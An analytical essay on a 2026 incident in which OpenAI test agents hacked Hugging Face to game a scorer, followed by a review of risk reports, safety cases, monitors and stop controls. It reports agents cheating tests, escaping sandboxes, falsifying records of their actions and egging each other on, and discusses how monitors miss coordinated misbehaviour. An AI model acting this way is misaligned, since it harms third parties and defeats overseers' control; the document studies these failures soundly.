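The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. They had also concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would examine how they obtained the text and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

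Hugging Face's investigators believed the intruder was looking for solutions to the tasks. METR's explanation is probably better, because its researchers had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did on its servers. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

METR's evidence also has weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. In about 7% of the records, the recorded agents had falsified some of their own actions, although METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique.

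OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided free computing credits and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

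The most important limit is what the investigation left out. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover:

- the earlier incidents during training, or how the behaviour arose;
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the agents. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed and its decision to continue.

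### Sorting the causes

The agents' misalignment and capabilities explain why they tried to get out and were able to, but we need to analyze the system to explain why they had the opportunity and why nobody stopped them.

| Kind of analysis | Cause | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability and misalignment | Skill | The agents found previously unknown flaws, and went from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours |
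| Capability and misalignment | Persistence | They rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible |
| Capability and misalignment | Reward-seeking | They looked for ways to earn a passing score without doing the task as OpenAI intended |
| System | Shared credentials | Many separate agents used the same login to the same service |
| System | Missing monitoring | OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests |
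| System | Lost warnings | What staff saw in May and June did not inform the response in July |
| System | The decision to continue | Responders let the run go on in June, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after finding the service compromised |

The evidence on persistence is particularly clear. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents on harder tasks also tended to work for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

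OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, for example because they depended on files the agent could not reach. Agents searched their surroundings for another way to finish, sometimes found one, and received a reward for it. OpenAI later found that both this probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

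Some of the misalignment therefore came from faults in the system. A threat model that takes the agent's tendencies as given would leave out the broken tasks that encouraged them, and a system analysis that treats the agent as a fixed component would leave out that it was learning from those tasks. To find this cause, an analyst would have had to ask what the model was learning from each faulty training task.

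The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part. Testing each agent separately would still have missed the effect of this pressure, and the system analyses published before the incident were not much better suited to detecting it. The table of AI-specific causes by Barrett and colleagues, for instance, leaves out interactions among AI agents.

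It is hard to say which cause mattered most. OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet, so fixing individual weaknesses was not enough against agents with this much skill and persistence. But the agents could not have attacked anyone if OpenAI had kept the tests switched off until it understood what had happened. A pause without further investigation would probably only have postponed the problem, because the next test would have used the same model.

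### A dangerous test

Capability threat models treat a test as a source of information, but in July 2026 the test itself was the hazardous operation. OpenAI took a highly capable model, removed its usual safeguards, told it to hack, gave it some tasks that were probably impossible, and ran thousands of copies of it connected to a shared service.

Each of these choices except the impossible tasks had a reasonable purpose but also made the test more dangerous. A test with the filters on would underestimate what a criminal could do after getting around them, and one with little computing time would underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

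Other industries have had accidents during tests, including the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the submarine *Thresher*. Tests often take equipment close to its limits, and staff may accept unusual conditions because they expect them to be temporary.

A developer tests a model to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards, but running the test safely may require those safeguards. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing containment for the most capable model it could plausibly have, instead of waiting for a score. This wastes some money and time if the model turns out to be weaker, but basing containment on the previous model's score would leave the developer least prepared when capabilities jump.

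ExploitGym was also the wrong measure for this purpose because it scores agents as if each worked alone. METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. Some agents, for example, ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but gave the others useful information. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. If they were right, that capability came partly from the arrangement of agents and shared tools, and a single agent's score would have understated it.

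### Comparison with the delay scenarios of June 2026

Weeks before the attack, Carlucci and colleagues published an analysis that included four ways a company's command to stop an agent could come too late. OpenAI's report doesn't mention these scenarios, so the following comparison is an inference from the report's timeline.

| Delay scenario | Closest event | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow procedure | On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert | Uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't say what took the time |
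| Delayed feedback | The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came six days after the attack had ended | Good |
| Too much noise | On 27 June, responders saw suspicious activity in a test where hacking was expected | Weak, because OpenAI doesn't report a flood of alerts |
| Harm already spreading | OpenAI wiped the message board in July, but it had already trained the research model while agents could use the earlier one | Good, if the model had learned the habit |

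The delay on 19 July gave agents time to obtain credentials from OpenAI's internal systems and gain administrator access to a group of research computers before the company began stopping the tests.

The decision of 27 June doesn't match any of the four scenarios. The alert came 14 days before the breach, and responders investigated it and correctly concluded that agents were using the service as a message board. They had time to stop the run but judged that stopping it was unnecessary. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was a missing stop command, not a late one. Faster monitoring would not have helped unless it had also changed the responders' judgement.

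The June study by Carlucci and colleagues also concerned a different setting, a coding agent. OpenAI had reported nearly complete monitoring of internal coding, but that monitoring did not extend to the cyber tests. A company could therefore have followed the study's recommendations for its coding agents and left this danger in place. The same questions about who sees a problem and who can step in would have applied to the tests, but someone would first have had to include the tests in the system being analysed.

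Hindsight makes all of this look more obvious than it was. A reader who knows about the breach can pick out the four or five events that led to it, but the staff saw them among everything else happening in those weeks. Unusual network activity is also less surprising in a hacking test than elsewhere. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI received 200 similar alerts a year and only one preceded a serious attack, responders who never stopped a test would be right 99.5% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published how many such alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how unreasonable the advice of 27 June was.

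Four scenarios this broad would match parts of many other accidents, so the fit modestly supports the method. The evidence would be stronger if analysts using only information available in June had studied OpenAI's tests and singled out the shared service or the missing monitors.

### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI's position is that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected this activity. It gives several results from checks it made after the incident:

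- Its filters would have flagged what the agents were doing in ExploitGym as unsafe.
- The software and standing instructions that it uses in its products can cut the rate at which models attack infrastructure outside the test by a factor of more than 100.
- An automatic reviewer, which checks certain actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI examined.
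- Its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results are reasonably reassuring about customers' use of the models. METR did not evaluate the safeguards, but it also thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It is less clear how much the results show about making the tests safe, because the filters block the activity that ExploitGym measures. OpenAI can't measure how well the model hacks with the filters on, but monitoring and stronger isolation don't have this drawback.

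The hundredfold reduction is also less protective than it sounds when a company runs thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of attacking something outside the test. At least one almost certainly will. If the chance falls to 0.01% and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

(The starting rate and the number of agents are invented.) One agent may be enough if the agents can communicate. On 10 July, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and immediately shared them with the rest.

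The monitor's result also needs caution. OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so it should do well on the same incident. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the people who tuned the monitor had never seen. An alert also achieves nothing if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI has since set rules for when responders should pause a run.

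### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

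The complaint combines capability and system-level analysis. As quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report instead describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

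OpenAI's description is partly fair, since the company did not know the specific flaws that the agents exploited. But by 7 July, its staff had already seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take control of the shared service. Although an attack on Hugging Face in particular would have been hard to predict, another escape attempt was much easier to foresee, and OpenAI had evidence of that risk before it resumed the tests.

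Bonta goes further in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. Both are allegations. The published timeline, in which warnings did not reach the people who needed them, is consistent with a poor safety culture, but also with unclear responsibilities or staff who did not understand a new kind of problem. To support the claim about culture, the state would need evidence of motive, such as messages showing that managers kept tests running to meet a deadline.

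According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of failing to provide details of dozens of the others. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many were minor. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them, so the count alone doesn't show that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors.

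The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had improved its ability to detect such incidents far more than its ability to stop a run.

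OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company takes misalignment seriously, has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, and will continue to work with the attorney general. Similar incidents at other companies would weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture is the main cause, but they would not resolve the complaint about how OpenAI handled its own warnings.

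No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the filing. If the case continues, it could produce evidence on questions that METR's investigation did not cover, including who knew about the message board before July, whether anyone argued for stopping the tests, and why the 27 June responders thought it was safe to let the tests continue.

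## Risk reports, safety cases and staged reviews in 2026

OpenAI's staff could not have judged from capability scores alone whether their tests of July 2026 were safe to run, because safety also depended on a shared service, on monitors that OpenAI had not turned on and on the people who read the alerts. During 2026, companies and outside assessors wrote more assessments that cover a model together with its surroundings. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, METR assessed four companies at once, and OpenAI now wants a safety case before it continues its most advanced training runs.

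### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and introduced regular risk reports. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

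The reasoning is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace. That is a real problem for any company acting alone, but every company in a close race can make the same argument. The condition is therefore least likely to hold anyone back when the race is tightest and safeguards are most likely to lag. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

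Under the old policy, a finding that safeguards were inadequate was supposed to stop work. Now a worrying risk report mainly gives Anthropic's leaders, its reviewers and the public information they can act on. Later, in April, Anthropic strengthened the reviewers' position by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

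### From threat model to risk rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview and shows how such an argument proceeds. The threat model is close to one that Anthropic set out in February. In it, powerful organisations, such as AI developers or governments, use a model for a lot of important work, including critical code. The model uses that access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in certain situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Google DeepMind's threat models exclude such mistakes, so Anthropic's version is a little closer to system-level analysis.

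The assessment then runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic considers how people use the model, how earlier models behaved, and how training could have produced bad goals.
2. It examines the training tasks and data, and has testers try to defeat the monitoring of training. It also asks whether training has taught the model to do well on the safety tests themselves, which would make good results uninformative.
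3. It tests the abilities the threat would require, such as reasoning that doesn't show in the model's written text, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.
4. It sets these abilities against the safeguards: safer training tasks, alignment tests, monitoring of internal use, and security controls.
5. It gives an overall rating.

The third step helps establish how far the fourth can be relied on. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a strong safeguard if the model can't do difficult planning without writing it down, and a weak one if it can. The argument therefore uses capability tests to judge a safeguard, which a threshold alone doesn't do.

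Anthropic had found the model willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions of it try to hide the misbehavior. The company judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, and rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Risk from misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
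| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Its models up to mid-July | Low |

The first row comes from a pilot by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which Anthropic released with an internal review and a review by METR. The last row comes from a 186-page report published on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the month of the Mythos Preview assessment.

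Anthropic deserves credit for changing its rating when the evidence changed. But the ratings are words, so a reader can't tell whether going from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk. The ratings are also hard to compare with a numerical risk tolerance.

### Where reviewers and events found weaknesses

The August report contains three arguments, on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most developed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account, describes the other two as less formal.

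METR had already criticised the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers fault the report's analytical rigour and say they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". They could make this point without showing that the risk was high, so outside review can catch a weak argument even when its conclusion is right.

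By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were no longer hard enough to measure its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the new rating as "low", with less confidence, and treats it as unchanged from February, although METR's review gives the February conclusion as "very low".

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and once it did, it worsened its rating for known types of weapons.

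The contractors were presumably doing paid work, so most of the 133 million chats were probably harmless. More importantly, Anthropic published its February risk report nine months into the gap, when its account of the safeguard was wrong for about 12 million conversations a month. Better tests of the classifier would not have revealed this, because the classifier may have worked perfectly wherever Anthropic ran it. The people writing a risk report can find such a gap only by checking company practice, in this case which traffic passed through the classifier.

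### METR's assessment of four companies

An advantage of METR's approach is that the company under assessment doesn't write the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read non-public information about how the companies used them. METR assessed each company instead of each model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. This suits models that stay inside a company, which the European code might not require anyone to assess fully.

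METR looked for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

Tests of ability mostly show whether agents could start a rogue deployment, while their opportunity to do so depends on the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies it examined plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The conclusion is based on METR's own tests, information from the companies, published system cards and a recent exercise in which red-teamers worked inside a company. "Minimal" matters here because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going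 once people begin to look for it.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a secondary summary, reports 44 documented incidents of misalignment. According to the summary, cheating accounted for 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks, and monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

Cheating on a task can be evidence of a motive for worse behavior. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to pass a test. METR was therefore right to consider this kind of motive, although nobody could have predicted that particular attack from the 16% figure.

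The monitors' figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether their misses are independent. An agent that has to take several steps unnoticed is much more likely to succeed if a single weakness in the monitors hides every step.

The 44 incidents also can't be turned into a rate without the number of sessions. The rate would be 4.4 per million if there were 10 million sessions, and 0.044 per million if there were a billion. Closer monitoring would raise the number of incidents found, as with California's count of OpenAI's incidents.

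METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. The companies might have refused to take part without this arrangement, and METR still reached an unwelcome conclusion, but readers can't know what the withheld evidence would have added.

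METR also focused narrowly on agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company. URIBurner notes that this leaves out indirect ways AI could undermine human control. For instance, people would have less control, even without a rogue deployment, if staff gradually came to depend on an agent's summaries and stopped checking them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Anthropic's and METR's reports both contain arguments, but neither company's readers can always see which piece of evidence supports which conclusion. A safety case is meant to make this explicit. British nuclear regulators introduced the idea formally in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it. The author states a claim, gives an argument for why certain evidence would support it, and supplies the evidence. For the coding agent with write access, the main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to use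 on the company's software for the next three months. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful changes rarely reach customers | A monitor and a reviewer check every change, and they fail for different reasons | The share of planted flaws that each one misses, and that both miss |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | Detecting, deciding and stopping together take less time than irreversible damage | Timed drills, some of them at night |
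| An update won't invalidate the case | The company tests its monitor on each new model before staff get access | Dated test results and access records |

A critic can challenge any column. In the first row, the evidence might be accurate but the argument wrong, for example if the two checks often miss the same planted flaws and so don't fail for different reasons.

The argument linking a claim to its evidence is the easiest part to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety assurance researchers at the University of York, criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. If that evidence were a low score on a hacking test, for example, the missing argument would have to explain why the test covers the attacks that matter and why the model would not do better with more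 tools or time.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI by citing their success in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what those industries do. If none of the relevant methods carry over, the comparison doesn't support using safety cases for frontier AI.

AI safety cases differ most from established ones in their timing. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and they keep it up to date until they retire the system. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made many design decisions that reduce the chance of a crash, and testing is only one check on those decisions. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include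 what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

They also argue that more capable and less transparent systems need a well-run organisation around them more than other systems do. They reject the view, which they find implied in earlier work on AI safety cases, that organisational culture is relevant only to less capable systems. The Hugging Face incident four months later supports their argument, since capable agents got as far as they did partly because warnings did not reach the people they were meant for.

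The proposed remedy, a through-life safety case, is less certain to work. A design decision is good evidence if people know what effect it will have. Aircraft engineers can calculate how a thicker part will behave under load, but AI developers often can't say what goals a change to the training tasks will produce. A through-life case would record such decisions and make them easier to question, though much of it would still depend on tests.

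A safety case can also become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, because safety cases make people reason worse. Someone who has to argue for a conclusion may well stop looking for evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies more to the versions used for AI than to the original method. Both agree that a document written to confirm a decision is of little use.

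### OpenAI's requirements for training

OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The proposal partly answers the objection about timing, because training comes well before release.

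OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This doubt is reasonable, but it means that OpenAI may approve a training run based on a document that it would not call a full safety case.

The proposal followed several changes OpenAI announced on 18 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI made them compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been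 monitoring the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated it.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It is unclear whether the new version has been published. It was not among the newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page, dated 30 October to 9 November, but the company could have published it earlier or elsewhere. Until it is replaced, the April 2025 version determines who advises and who decides on severe risks.

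Control Room, a system announced on 9 November, connects the safety cases to the machines that run the models. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job that runs agents must have a link to an approved safety case. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

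This addresses one part of the delay that Carlucci and colleagues analysed. In the earlier example, nobody could undo the agent's changes after 40 minutes. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the stop takes 35 seconds, people have a little over nine minutes to decide whether to stop the agent. OpenAI has had trouble with this decision before. Responders in June chose to let the run continue, and California alleges that in September a run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected a problem.

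Control Room can also accept a stop order directly from a monitoring system, which would remove most of the time spent deciding whether to stop a model. But a false alarm would then interrupt someone's research. If that happened often, staff would have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive or ask for exceptions, so several controls could weaken at once. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

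### Four layers and three stages

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together. It describes four layers of protection: aligning the model, isolating it in sandboxes, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring. The relative importance of these layers changes during the model's life.

| Stage | Main protection | What the model can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
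| Research | Several layers of isolation | No live internet during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Potentially the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems |
| External deployment | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale | Whatever customers connect it to |

OpenAI acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident showed it could not rely on sandboxes alone. The escape of 20 September, which exploited a configuration error, was further evidence of this, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

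A review matters most between research and internal deployment, because the model then loses much of its isolation. The evidence for deploying it comes largely from the sandbox, where it had no staff messages to read and no internal systems to change. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Reviewers at this stage should therefore be able to return a model to research, and should treat the first weeks of internal use as a further test.

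OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This may be the most valuable of the changes, provided that OpenAI checks the coverage, because in July a gap in coverage did more damage than any weakness in the monitor. Anthropic also overestimated what its classifiers covered.

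### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI's most direct evidence that monitoring would now work is its replay of the July incident, in which its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with that kind of behaviour in mind, and a good monitor and a bad one could both pass such a test. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of all dangerous behaviour. Another has learned to recognise what happened in July but catches only 30% of anything else. Both raise the alarm on the July records, so the replay can't tell them apart. If OpenAI instead tried each monitor on ten new kinds of incident, the first would have a 93% chance of catching at least eight, and the second a 0.2% chance. (The monitors and their rates are invented.)

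A replay also keeps the agents' behaviour fixed, but live agents might respond to the monitor, and a newer model might misbehave in a way that leaves different signs. The replay also does not test what responders would do with the alert.

The September incident is better evidence because nobody had tuned the monitor to it. The Insider reports that the monitor detected the model's contact with an outside chatbot. This is one success, but OpenAI can't count any incidents the monitor missed. In a fuller test, outsiders would invent incidents, plant them on ordinary working days without warning the responders, and record both when the alert arrives and what the responders do.

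### The embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
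| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
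| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work resembles an independent check of a safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that models don't do this in demanding tests, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim relies heavily on the fourth, because the absence of known attempts would be much weaker evidence if models could hide such reasoning.

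Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a result that is merely embarrassing. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are restrictive, but they at least let readers see where evidence is missing.

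Critics compare the agreements with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give assessors access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the team members and has agreed different terms with each team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

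The critics are right that this is not the access an employee has, but how much that matters depends on what the assessors want to find out. METR can learn a great deal about a training run from the model's saved versions and the monitoring records. But to find lost warnings like those before the July breach, an assessor would have to read staff messages and talk to people the company had not chosen. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

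### Company practice and effects on society

All three processes examine organisational practice to some extent. Anthropic's reports cover internal use, monitoring and security, the answer to METR's question about opportunity depends on how a company supervises its agents, and OpenAI's guidelines include operations and incident investigation. After July, OpenAI also planned to centralise its incident response, which addresses the earlier failure of warnings to reach the right people. But describing a procedure doesn't show that people follow it, so an assessor would also want to know how often a reviewer has refused a safety case, how long responders take to stop a run, and what happened to the last person who asked for a delay.

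Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI moved 25% of its product engineers to safety work for what he called its first safety sprint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a major cultural change across the industry. Moving that many engineers takes them off product work, so it is more convincing evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a statement of values. But a sprint is temporary, and neither remark shows whether a junior engineer could now stop a test.

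Effects on society receive much less attention. Anthropic deliberately limits its risk reports to a few catastrophic risks, and METR's report covers harm that begins inside a company. OpenAI's third stage deals with misuse by customers, while its work on teenagers' safety appears in separate publications. A safety case could include a claim such as "regular users don't become more isolated", with surveys as evidence, but the September guidelines are for training runs, when the model has no users to survey.

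Altman defends releasing models gradually by arguing that some risks appear only in real-world use. That is true of many effects on society and of the GPT-4o update. But it is a poor defence for the July incident, because most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release. A company that relies on public use to reveal a product's risks also has to measure those effects after release and be willing to withdraw the product if they are bad.
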